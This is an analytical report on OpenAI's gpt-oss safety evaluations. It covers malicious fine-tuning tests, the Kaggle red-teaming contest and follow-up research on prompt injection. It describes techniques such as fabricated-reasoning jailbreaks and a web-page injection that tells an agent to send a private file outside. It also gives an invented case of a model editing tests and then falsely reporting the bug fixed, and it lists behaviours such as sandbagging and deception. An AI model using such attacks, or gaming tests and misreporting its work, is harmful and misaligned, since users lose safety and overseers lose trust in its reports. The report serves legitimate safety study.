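The counts of urgent items don't quite add up either. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made only five between them, but subtracting METR's six urgent items from OpenAI's 12 leaves six for them. The numbers fit if OpenAI counted one more of METR's recommendations as urgent than METR did.

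Many of METR's suggestions concerned ProtocolQA, the test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, so an error in that test could decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had in fact overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. After the review, OpenAI also added the protocols with planted mistakes to its training data and introduced TroubleshootingBench. Much of the best evidence about gpt-oss's biology skills comes from these changes.

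OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and did not say who had made them. One was to use best-of-N, which means choosing the best of several attempts by the model, on every test. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little benefit from extending it to the rest. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the High criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap.

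The remaining recommendation concerned attackers who use two models. An attacker could use a stronger closed model for every step it will help with, and gpt-oss only where the closed model refuses. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to score such combinations. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all its test questions, because most of them are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the result would reveal little. That is a fair point about the existing tests, but it also means they could not measure this use of gpt-oss. OpenAI would have needed more questions that closed models refuse.

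### Thresholds that only OpenAI knows

METR asked OpenAI which expert scores a model would have to exceed to count as High, and why. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process covering test results, threat models, available safeguards and more. The Preparedness Framework also calls for a judgement based on all the evidence. When METR raised the question again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning levels it had fixed before testing. It did not share the levels, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

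It is reasonable to use some judgement in deciding whether a model has High capability, since no test measures it directly. But the hidden criteria matter for gpt-oss because its scores fell on both sides of the expert baselines. After the hostile training, gpt-oss-120b scored far above the experts on the long-form questions, well below them on both troubleshooting tests, and between the two expert baselines on tacit knowledge. If High capability requires beating the experts on every test, gpt-oss was clearly below it. If beating them on half the tests is enough, the answer depends on which baseline OpenAI used for tacit knowledge.

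OpenAI's past decisions suggest a strict rule for rating a model High, since it judged o3 to be below that level even though o3 had passed three of the four evaluations. It also disclosed using the 80th percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold. Outsiders have to infer the rest. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers share their current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation, and update them as the tests change.

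Other developers leave outsiders in a similar position. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, AI companies compete on performance in public leaderboards but test safety in private, against their own standards and with no obligation to publish. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and to develop a classified benchmarking process. That could give officials a standard the developers did not write, but the public would not see the classified part.

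### Rivals without the hostile training

OpenAI had not given the three rival open models the same hostile training. Wallace and colleagues replied that they lacked the capacity to retrain every rival. They also expected most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss, so any rival that still scored higher would be more capable.

This reasoning is sound but limited, and it means the release may have added less risk than the scores suggest. The unequal treatment is a bigger problem for judging how dangerous open models already were in August 2025, because OpenAI measured the worst case for only one of them.

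SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so OpenAI's argument that other open models had caught up relies on comparisons OpenAI ran itself.

Test scores also don't measure how convenient a model is to misuse. Wallace and colleagues said they had not accounted for how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, or how often it makes things up. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor, so it could appeal to an attacker who cannot run a larger model with the same scores. But without a browser, it gave incorrect answers to 78 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A novice following a laboratory procedure might not notice such errors. OpenAI did not report how the rival open models did on that test.

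### Limited data and simple tools

A better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their cybersecurity exercises included many cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Their scaffolding, the software around the model, was also basic, with little more than a browser or a terminal. Earlier research had shown that models do better at attacks when the scaffolding tracks progress and hands parts of the job to other agents. Specialised security tools or combining several models might have helped too.

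OpenAI answers that it tried several low-effort improvements in cybersecurity and none added more than four percentage points. But it had not tried most of the methods on its own list, and in the model card it described its scores on the hacking exercises as likely lower bounds. The objection is weaker in biology. The hostile gpt-oss scored more than 10 points below the experts on both troubleshooting tests, and somewhat better tools would probably not close gaps of that size.

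Missing knowledge is harder to assess because OpenAI did not test what an attacker would gain by restoring the biology documents it had filtered out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards for open models, cites gpt-oss as a case where filtering did not work. In other studies, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. But OpenAI tested only the effect of halving its ordinary biology data, so its findings may not conflict with those studies.

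The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, took part in one of the more encouraging studies. It reported in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that removing harmful training data could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. If OpenAI's filter was anywhere near as effective, restoring the documents it removed could help an attacker more than reinforcement learning did, though the attacker would first have to collect them and pay for the extra training. An attacker could supply some of that knowledge more cheaply by letting the model read it while it works. Casper and colleagues noted that a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. OpenAI's test partly covered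 this, because gpt-oss could search the web.

### How small steps can add up

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on the model's low marginal risk. The argument is that if gpt-oss can do nothing dangerous that other free models cannot, withholding it protects nobody, because an attacker will use one of the others. This reasoning works well for a single decision but can go wrong over a series of releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

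Suppose that dangerous capability could be measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and that severe harm becomes likely at 60. The best open model is at 40, and developers regard an increase of up to 3 points as small. If each new model adds exactly 3, the best open model after n releases is at

40 + 3n

The first release reaches 43 and the sixth reaches 58. The seventh reaches 61, past the danger level, but its developer can truthfully report the same small increase as the other six. With a new release every three months, passing the danger level would take 21 months. The rule would not stop later releases either, because it limits only the size of each step.

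Noise makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues reported that some of their error margins were several percentage points wide, so a real increase of 3 points might look like no increase.

A developer could instead compare every release with the best open model on a fixed date. In the example, the second release would then count as an increase of 6 and the seventh as 21. Or the developer could refuse to release any model above 60, even one that adds little to existing open models. The seventh developer could reasonably object that, if it acts alone, holding back a model at 61 would achieve little because attackers already have one at 58. A fixed limit therefore works best if all the leading developers observe it, or if a government makes them.

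Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any clear jump, and said that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, since it also judged the model to be below High. That answers the objection for this release, provided OpenAI set the High threshold at a sensible level, which outsiders cannot check.

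Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking joined the comparison group while OpenAI was still testing, which made gpt-oss look like less of an advance even though it was no less capable than before. Wallace and colleagues expected that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. They thought safe releases would then require new techniques, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model for certain tasks, and better defences in society against biological and cyber threats.

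### Who took up the method

OpenAI hoped that other developers would use its approach. The general idea soon gained official support when UK AISI, on 29 August 2025, called worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". UK AISI did not mention OpenAI's paper, and researchers had been studying this kind of tampering for years, so OpenAI can't take all the credit.

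Other developers were slower to adopt this kind of testing. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations as of October. Only OpenAI reported tests in which it had tampered with its own model. The documentation for the other nine, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, mentioned no such tests. At least one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, came out before gpt-oss, so its developer could not have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues cautioned that companies may run tests they do not report. Still, when their survey appeared in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release.

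In July 2026, Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, released an open-weight model called Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company was focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, and it offered Inkling for fine-tuning on its own platform, so retraining was part of the product as well as a risk. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published at the end of that month, describes how it fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. The company tested these versions for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and found that they remained comparable to existing open models. It cited the paper by Wallace and colleagues and credited OpenAI with the framework for this kind of testing.

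Thinking Machines reported only the part of the method that removes refusals, with no further training in biology or cybersecurity. Such a test can miss gains from further training. On tacit knowledge, for example, gpt-oss improved only after OpenAI had also trained it to use a browser. The Thinking Machines post gave conclusions but no scores.

Thinking Machines went further than OpenAI in other respects. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling itself. FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge and hacking skills, Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. It wrote that showing a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities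 is "important but not sufficient".

OpenAI's work also influenced a proposal from China. In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published a set of guidelines for releasing powerful open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cited OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity experiments as an example of how to estimate the risk from tampering. They called worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before release, and proposed several changes to OpenAI's approach:

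- Developers should test other kinds of tampering as well, such as editing the weights directly, compressing the model or merging it with another.
- They should consider attackers at four levels, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of an AI company. These levels interact, because one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.
- They should set lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones, because they cannot monitor or withdraw an open model.
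- They should regularly check whether the combined effect of many releases has changed what is safe to publish, since small increases can add up.

The last of these directly addresses the weakness in marginal risk, but Tse and colleagues did not give a number for how much cumulative increase would be too much.

Z.AI had already tried a more cautious release with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues described this process but did not report a malicious fine-tuning test of GLM-5.3. In this respect, the recommendations went beyond what developers had publicly shown they were doing.

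### How far open models have moved on

Newer open models have clearly surpassed the three that OpenAI used for comparison, at least in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, UK AISI compared leading open models with earlier closed ones. Open models released between January and September 2025, when OpenAI's comparison models came out, were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models. By mid-2026, the gap was 4 to 7 months, and the closed models had improved a great deal.

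The best open model in that test, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. The two tests used different networks, and OpenAI counted only complete attacks, so the results don't measure progress exactly.

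Attack attempts also became cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. Wallace and colleagues estimated 367 attempts per challenge for gpt-oss. At $1.19 each, those attempts would cost less than $440, so price is no longer much of a barrier to repeated attempts, although V4-Pro is weaker than Opus 4.6 and the tasks differ.

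UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have since found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

The evidence on biology is less direct. UK AISI found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind. That finding covers frontier models in general and does not show that any open model has reached this level. But the same report puts open models only four to eight months behind closed ones overall. If biology follows the general pattern, open models already have this skill or soon will.

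gpt-oss is now a less important source of risk because an attacker can download a better model. But these results do not settle whether OpenAI's estimate was right in August 2025. The institutes tested newer models, mostly in cybersecurity, and UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full capability. Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines found that removing refusals did not reveal unusual dangers, but its result concerns a different model.

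Another team could check OpenAI's findings directly by retraining gpt-oss-120b with more data and better tools and seeing whether it beats OpenAI's scores by a wide margin. Anyone with the money and expertise can try, since the weights are public. Casper and colleagues put 120b's downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. Repeating OpenAI's exact comparison is harder, because OpenAI kept its hostile versions of the model and its tacit knowledge questions private.

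## How the Kaggle red-teaming challenge was run and what it delivered

On 5 August 2025, the day it released the gpt-oss models, OpenAI launched a three-week contest on Kaggle to find new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could enter, whereas OpenAI's own staff ran the malicious fine-tuning test. The contest drew more than 600 submissions, and ten of them won $50,000 each.

### Rules and topics

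Submissions closed just before midnight UTC on 26 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI scheduled judging for 27 August to 11 September, the winners' announcement for 15 September and an online workshop for 7 October. The news site Turkmenportal (2025) reported that each team could have up to five members and make one submission. A submission could contain up to five separate issues.

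According to an event listing for the *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, each team's main document had to be a write-up covering its strategy, how it discovered the problems, its tools, its threat analysis and the lessons it had learned. Teams uploaded each finding as a separate dataset in JSON, a machine-readable format. They could also add a notebook of runnable code so that others could repeat the experiment. Sharing reusable tools could raise a team's score. Teams had to keep all their findings private until the deadline.

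The privacy rule made copying harder, but it also kept teams from checking one another's results or noticing that they were working on the same flaw. Some attacks were posted online anyway, and Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared their own with these in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, a version of their contest write-up. They asked the University of Chicago researchers behind one of these attacks for their code but got no reply before the deadline, so they rebuilt the attack from a blog post. They also ran out of time to finish one of their tests. Teams had only three weeks to study the model, which came out on the day the contest began.

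OpenAI suggested topics but allowed any method. The lists in Infosecurity Magazine and in Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, a critical essay about the contest, overlap and together name nine:

- **Reward hacking:** the model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task.
- **Deception:** it knowingly states falsehoods to achieve a goal.
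- **Hidden motivations:** its internal goals differ from those its developer trained it to pursue.
- **Sabotage:** it deliberately damages the work it is supposed to do.
- **Inappropriate tool use:** it uses software in ways it should not, such as deleting files it was told to keep.
- **Data exfiltration:** it sends private data to someone who should not have it.
- **Sandbagging:** it deliberately does worse on a test than it could.
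- **Evaluation awareness:** it recognises that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result.
- **Chain-of-thought manipulation:** someone interferes with its reasoning text, for example by planting false reasoning.

Most of these concern how a model behaves while it carries out a task. The list does not include whether a model will answer a forbidden question, the usual subject of jailbreaking, but several teams studied that too.

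### What the scoring rewarded

Infosecurity Magazine named four of the judges' criteria: how severe the harm is, how broad it is, how novel the finding is and how easily others can reproduce it. The judges also considered methodological insight, meaning what the work teaches others about finding such problems.

Take an invented example. A team gives 20b access to some code and asks it to fix a bug so that an automated test passes. In 43 of 50 runs, the model changes the test instead of fixing the bug, then tells the user that the bug is gone. Suppose the judges mark each criterion from 0 to 10 and weight them equally. They might score the finding like this:

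| Criterion | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 | Faulty software could reach users, but a programmer who reads the changes will notice |
| Breadth | 6 | It happens in several programming languages and could affect anyone who uses the model to write code |
| Novelty | 3 | Researchers have seen other models do the same |
| Reproducibility | 9 | The team's notebook gives the same result when the judges run it |
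| Methodological insight | 5 | The team wrote a script that generates similar tasks, but the approach is standard |
| Total | 27 of 50 | |

The team could gain the most points by finding something new about the behaviour. If it discovered that the model cheats only when the instructions mention a deadline, the judges might raise both novelty and insight to 7, for a total of 33. Making the bug more dangerous would help less, because severity is only one of five criteria.

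Three of the five criteria measure a finding's value to other researchers, and two measure harm. If each criterion was worth up to 10 points, a very severe but already well-known attack could score at most 30, because it would earn nothing for novelty or insight. A moderately harmful but new attack, with 5 points each for severity and breadth, could score 40. OpenAI may have weighted the criteria differently, which would change these totals, but the contest's stated aim also included novelty.

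Reproducibility is hard to judge. The entrant ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, found that results varied widely between the companies that host gpt-oss and even between runs, so a judge could fail to repeat an experiment that a team had reported honestly. The judges gave ndurner an honourable mention, partly for work on sandbagging. One chart in the submission used the wrong baseline, which reversed the direction of a change, and ndurner announced a correction after the contest.

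The judges probably couldn't have checked everything. A copy of the contest rules on GitHub, titled *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, lists seven judges. Three worked at OpenAI, including D. Sculley, who hosted the contest. The others included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and researchers from Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. If only one judge read each submission, each judge would have had about 86 to read in 16 days, each with up to five findings. Unless other staff screened the entries first, the judges had little time to rerun experiments.

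OpenAI wrote the topics and the rules, but four of the seven judges came from outside the company. Outsiders therefore had more say over the prizes than over the fine-tuning test, where OpenAI's staff decided which recommendations to accept.

### Who took part and who won

Accounts of the contest give very different participation figures. The copy on GitHub shows 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. MCML, a German research centre whose team did well, reported over 5,900 participants and more than 600 submissions in *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The GitHub copy is undated, but the figures are consistent if it was made before the deadline. Sign-ups would then have grown by about 6 percent afterwards, while submissions almost tripled. Teams had little reason to submit early, since each could make only one submission.

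Weedon quoted OpenAI as hoping for "thousands of independent minds". The number who did serious work is uncertain. Each team could make one submission and have at most five members, so 600 submissions came from between 600 and 3,000 people, or 10 to 51 percent of those who signed up. Others may have experimented with the model without submitting anything.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a smaller contest, a ten-day AI red-teaming event that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217, or 43 percent, were active. At the same rate, about 2,500 of the Kaggle entrants would have been active. But the share who finished on Kaggle was probably lower, because entrants had to find a new flaw and write it up, which takes much more effort than attempting a ready-made challenge, as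 people did at the smaller event.

OpenAI's prize fund was large for a red-teaming contest. It was almost three times the $171,800 offered in an earlier contest, which Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, had described as the largest to date. OpenAI split the fund equally among ten winners from 600 submissions, so a team's average chance of a prize was roughly one in 60, and the fund averaged about $830 per submission. Kaggle awarded none of its usual points or medals.

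OpenAI announced the winners in a post on Kaggle. One winner was a joint team from University College London and Holistic AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risks. Holistic AI (2025) announced its $50,000 prize on 23 September, about a week after OpenAI planned to name the winners. The team's paper, *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025), compared attacks on 20b alone with attacks on a system of AI agents built from it.

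The judges chose ten winners and gave other teams honourable mentions. MCML described its team as one of the top 20, and ndurner also referred to a top 20, so there were probably ten honourable mentions.

Fifteen of these teams presented their work at the online workshop in October. Sculley and Marks opened it with talks, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Some teams joined during the working morning in America, and others joined in the evening from Europe or India.

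### What the contest could not test

Contestants had to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b as released, so the contest did not test OpenAI's conclusion about malicious fine-tuning, which came from retraining gpt-oss-120b. Weedon described the contest as covering both models, but its title names only gpt-oss-20b.

Choosing 20b opened the contest to more people, because the model could run on a good home computer. Lin and colleagues used a gaming graphics card as well as expensive H100 data-centre processors. But 120b may not have every weakness found in 20b, so someone would have to test each finding on the larger model before assuming it applies there.

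Neither exercise tested what an attacker could do by retraining 20b. But 20b is the weaker model, so if hostile training could not bring 120b to OpenAI's High level, it probably could not bring 20b there either.

Having the weights still helped the entrants, who could control the exact text that 20b received and record its activations, the internal numerical states it computes while processing that text. Companies don't normally give users access to a hosted model's activations. Charles Ye and Jasmine C., whose entry was ndurner's favourite, trained a classifier on 20b's activations to investigate why their attack worked.

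Retraining would have created a different model, so a flaw that appeared only afterwards would not have been a flaw in the one OpenAI released. It is less clear whether the rules prohibited retraining altogether. Lin and colleagues assumed in their work that even the strongest attacker could not change the weights, but AIGym's *Model Card* describes a fine-tuned version of 20b that its makers created to take part in the contest. They may have used it to find flaws in the original, or they may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, the contest did not test how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss through training.

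### Criticism of what OpenAI asked for

In an essay published two days after the contest opened, Jen Weedon, who has led red-teaming and safety work at technology companies, commended OpenAI for inviting the public to take part. She also welcomed the attention to problems beyond content moderation. Victoria Westerhoff, who directs AI red-teaming at Microsoft, praised the approach in comments to Infosecurity Magazine and said she hoped people from other fields, such as neuroscience, would enter AI security.

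Weedon's main criticism was that OpenAI asked only for problems nobody had found before. This excluded known problems such as, in her examples, child sexual abuse material, misinformation, emotional attachments to chatbots that can end in tragedy, and models that work worse in some languages than in others. OpenAI had not explained which problems it counted as known or what it had done about them, so entrants could not be sure that a finding was new, and the public could not tell whether OpenAI had dealt with the known ones.

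A later experiment supports her view that instructions affect what red-teamers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises to name different harms, sometimes broadly and sometimes in detail. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting versions and tried them on five open-weight models. A second AI model judged whether the attacks had worked.

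Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted an attack's odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 15 percent of attacks succeed, multiplying the odds by 1.24 raises the success rate to about 18 percent, and multiplying by 1.31 raises it to about 19 percent. These changes are modest, but they mean a low count of some type of harm may partly reflect what the organisers asked for.

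Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7 percent, compared with 14.4 percent without them) and less often when the instructions defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues warned that other differences between the five original exercises could explain both results, because the examples and definitions came with the original texts.

They used AI attackers and did not study the Kaggle contest. People with three weeks and a chance at $50,000 may wander further from their instructions than a model that has to produce 20 attacks at a time. But Feffer and colleagues' more basic point applies to any exercise. If nobody was asked to look for a harm, failing to find it does not show that it is absent.

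The best reply to Weedon is that a prize contest is a poor way to measure known problems and is more useful for finding ones that nobody has written a test for. A developer can test for known problems by running the same set of questions on every new model. If OpenAI had paid for familiar jailbreaks, the judges might have received hundreds of copies of them.

Teams could also submit familiar harms if they found a new way to cause them. Wicaksono and colleagues won with harmful requests taken from HarmBench, a standard public collection. Their contribution was to compare the model alone with the same model working as an agent.

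This reply works only if the developer tests for known problems and fixes what it finds. OpenAI had published some results from such tests in the model card, including tests against known jailbreaks, but it did not give entrants the list of known issues that Weedon wanted.

She also asked how OpenAI would weigh different points of view, which risks it would fix first, and whether the findings would lead to changes or "merely documentation". Without answers, she argued, outsiders could not distinguish useful safety work from "accountability theater". OpenAI had already promised to publish a report, where it could answer these questions.

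### The promised report and dataset

OpenAI had promised the report and an evaluation dataset so that others could "immediately benefit" from the findings. Developers could have run the dataset's tests on their own models, and researchers could have checked whether the same flaws persisted in later versions. Weedon quoted OpenAI's reasoning that "every new issue found can become a reusable test".

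Searches of the web, news sites and research preprints on 6 December 2026, 14 months after the workshop, found neither the report nor the dataset. OpenAI may still have published them, since the searches did not reach Kaggle's own pages, where it announced the winners. If they are there, they have attracted little notice elsewhere.

Other organisers have published results. Gray Swan released a summary of its contest, which OpenAI co-sponsored with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Bozdemir and colleagues had released an analysis of the September 2025 event by October. They reported that about 98 percent of active participants solved the introductory task and about 34 percent solved the last one.

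Those contests were easier to summarise. Bozdemir and colleagues had 11 set challenges, so they could count who solved each one. Gray Swan used automated judging, and UK AISI reviewed appeals by hand. OpenAI let teams choose their own problems and methods, and the 600 submissions could have contained as many as 3,000 findings. To build a reliable dataset, it would have to rerun the experiments, remove duplicates and turn what remained into tests that work on other models. This work could explain a long delay, though OpenAI chose the format and made the promise at the same time.

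Researchers can still use the teams' own material. Holistic AI linked to its team's write-up on Kaggle, Lin and colleagues put a detailed appendix on GitHub, and Wicaksono and colleagues released a dataset of the agent actions they had attacked. These files may not have gone through the validation that OpenAI promised, so anyone combining them into one test set would have to check for errors themselves, such as the one in ndurner's chart.

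## What challenge entrants found about gpt-oss

The best-documented entry in the Kaggle challenge bears on why gpt-oss is worse than o4-mini at ranking instructions by their source, a question OpenAI left open in the model card. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, two independent researchers, won a prize for the entry, then developed it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT into a paper for ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) concluded that gpt-oss identifies who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, and much less by the role label attached to it.

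### The gap OpenAI could not explain

In the model card, OpenAI (2025) reported how often each model passed tests in which a user tried to overturn an instruction from the system or developer message, in percent:

| | 120b | 20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Resisting hijacking by the user | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Withholding a phrase (system message) | 91.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 |
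| Withholding a password (system message) | 96.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 |
| Withholding a phrase (developer message) | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |
| Withholding a password (developer message) | 100.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

In the hijacking test, the user tries to make the model output a phrase that the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. gpt-oss-20b failed 36 percent of the time and o4-mini failed 8 percent. gpt-oss-120b did better, and on developer messages it matched or beat o4-mini. But it revealed the system message in about 17 percent of tests, compared with less than 1 percent for o4-mini.

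Both gpt-oss models resist known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, so a general readiness to comply doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI pointed out that, because of the gap, a developer who discovers a jailbreak may be less able to block it with a system message in gpt-oss than OpenAI is in o4-mini.

A model can fail such tests either because it follows an instruction despite correctly identifying it as the user's, or because it fails to identify where the instruction came from. The output looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined 20b's activations.

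### How a role probe works

A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could learn to recognise writing style instead of the label if it were trained on ordinary conversations, because the two go together there. Text labelled as the user's tends to contain requests, and text labelled as reasoning tends to be terse and analytical.

Ye and colleagues separated the two as follows:

1. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from large collections of web text, avoiding text written as instructions or chat.
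2. They made five copies of each passage and gave each copy a different label: system, user, reasoning, assistant's answer or tool output. (In gpt-oss, reasoning is technically a channel of the assistant role, but they treated it as a role of its own.)
3. They ran all the copies through the model and recorded the activations for every token in the passage, leaving out the tokens that made up the labels.
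4. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the activations for a single token, which label was around it.

The five copies of a passage are identical, so the classifier can succeed only by detecting how the label changes the activations.

The classifier multiplies the activations h by a set of learned weights for each role and adds a constant, which gives a score s for that role. It then turns the five scores into probabilities:

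P(role r) = e^(s_r) / (sum of e^s over all five roles)

If a token scores 3 for reasoning, 1 for user and 0 for each other role, the probability for reasoning is 20.1 / 25.8, or 78 percent. Ye and colleagues call this probability the token's "CoTness", and they call the probability for user its "Userness".

They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web text it had not seen and could identify the roles in real conversations, which its training data did not include. The second requirement guards against a probe that has learned some quirk of the artificial data.

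### Style outweighs the label

Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short conversation in which a user asks 20b how to grow tomatoes. They ran it with the correct labels, with no labels, and with everything labelled as the user's. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as its original role, in percent:

| | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
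| The model's reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| The user's messages | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| The model's answers | 96 | 92 | 92 |

The probe worked as intended with the correct labels. Reasoning text averaged 85 percent on CoTness, the probe's score for reasoning, and everything else averaged 5 percent or less. The reasoning still scored 83 percent after Ye and colleagues removed the labels, which should have left the probe with nothing to detect. When they labelled the reasoning as the user's, it scored 85 percent for reasoning and only 2 percent for user.

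So writing that sounds like reasoning shifts gpt-oss-20b's activations in the same direction as the reasoning label does, and when the two conflict, the style has the stronger effect. Labels may still have some effect, since the user's own messages scored 7 points higher with a user label than with none.

The first test used only one conversation, about tomatoes, so they repeated it with 200 conversations from public datasets and four open-weight models. This time they labelled everything as tool output, to imitate a web page that contains text written like a user's request. The Userness of the users' messages fell only from 99.7 to 87.6 percent in gpt-oss-20b, and from 88.2 to 85.2 percent in gpt-oss-120b. It also stayed above 75 percent in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and a Qwen3 model, so the weakness is not specific to gpt-oss-20b or to OpenAI's training.

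For system messages, position matters more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, that message scored only about 5 percent for the system role, while unlabelled text at the start scored close to 100 percent.

This partly answers OpenAI's question. Ye and colleagues gave 20b 160 prompts in which a system message and a user message conflicted, and used the balance between the system and user scores to predict which instruction it would follow. Given one case where 20b followed the user's instruction and one where it didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for prompt length and 50 percent for guessing. Role confusion, as they call it, seems to be involved in some of 20b's failures. Outsiders can't yet use it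 to explain why o4-mini fails less often, because they have no access to o4-mini's activations.

### How probe scores predict failures

If 20b treats imitation reasoning as its own, it may also act on it. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding fabricated reasoning to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4 percent of harmful requests without the added reasoning. Adding it raised compliance to more than 80 percent for both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17 and 52 percent for the three GPT-5 models.

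Absurd fabricated arguments worked almost as often as plausible ones, 60 percent of the time compared with 63 percent. Style mattered much more. When another AI model reworded the same arguments in ordinary prose, average success fell from 61 to 10 percent.

In 20b, the fabricated reasoning averaged 79 percent CoTness, compared with 68 percent for the model's real reasoning in the same exchanges and 29 percent for the reworded versions. Ye and colleagues pooled all 626 attempts and grouped them by this score. In the lowest group, 9 percent of attempts succeeded, and in the highest, 90 percent. The score depends only on the input, so it can be computed before the model writes anything.

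Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. Working as an agent, gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They presented the same command in 212 ways, some of which attributed it to the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 percent of the time in the group with the highest.

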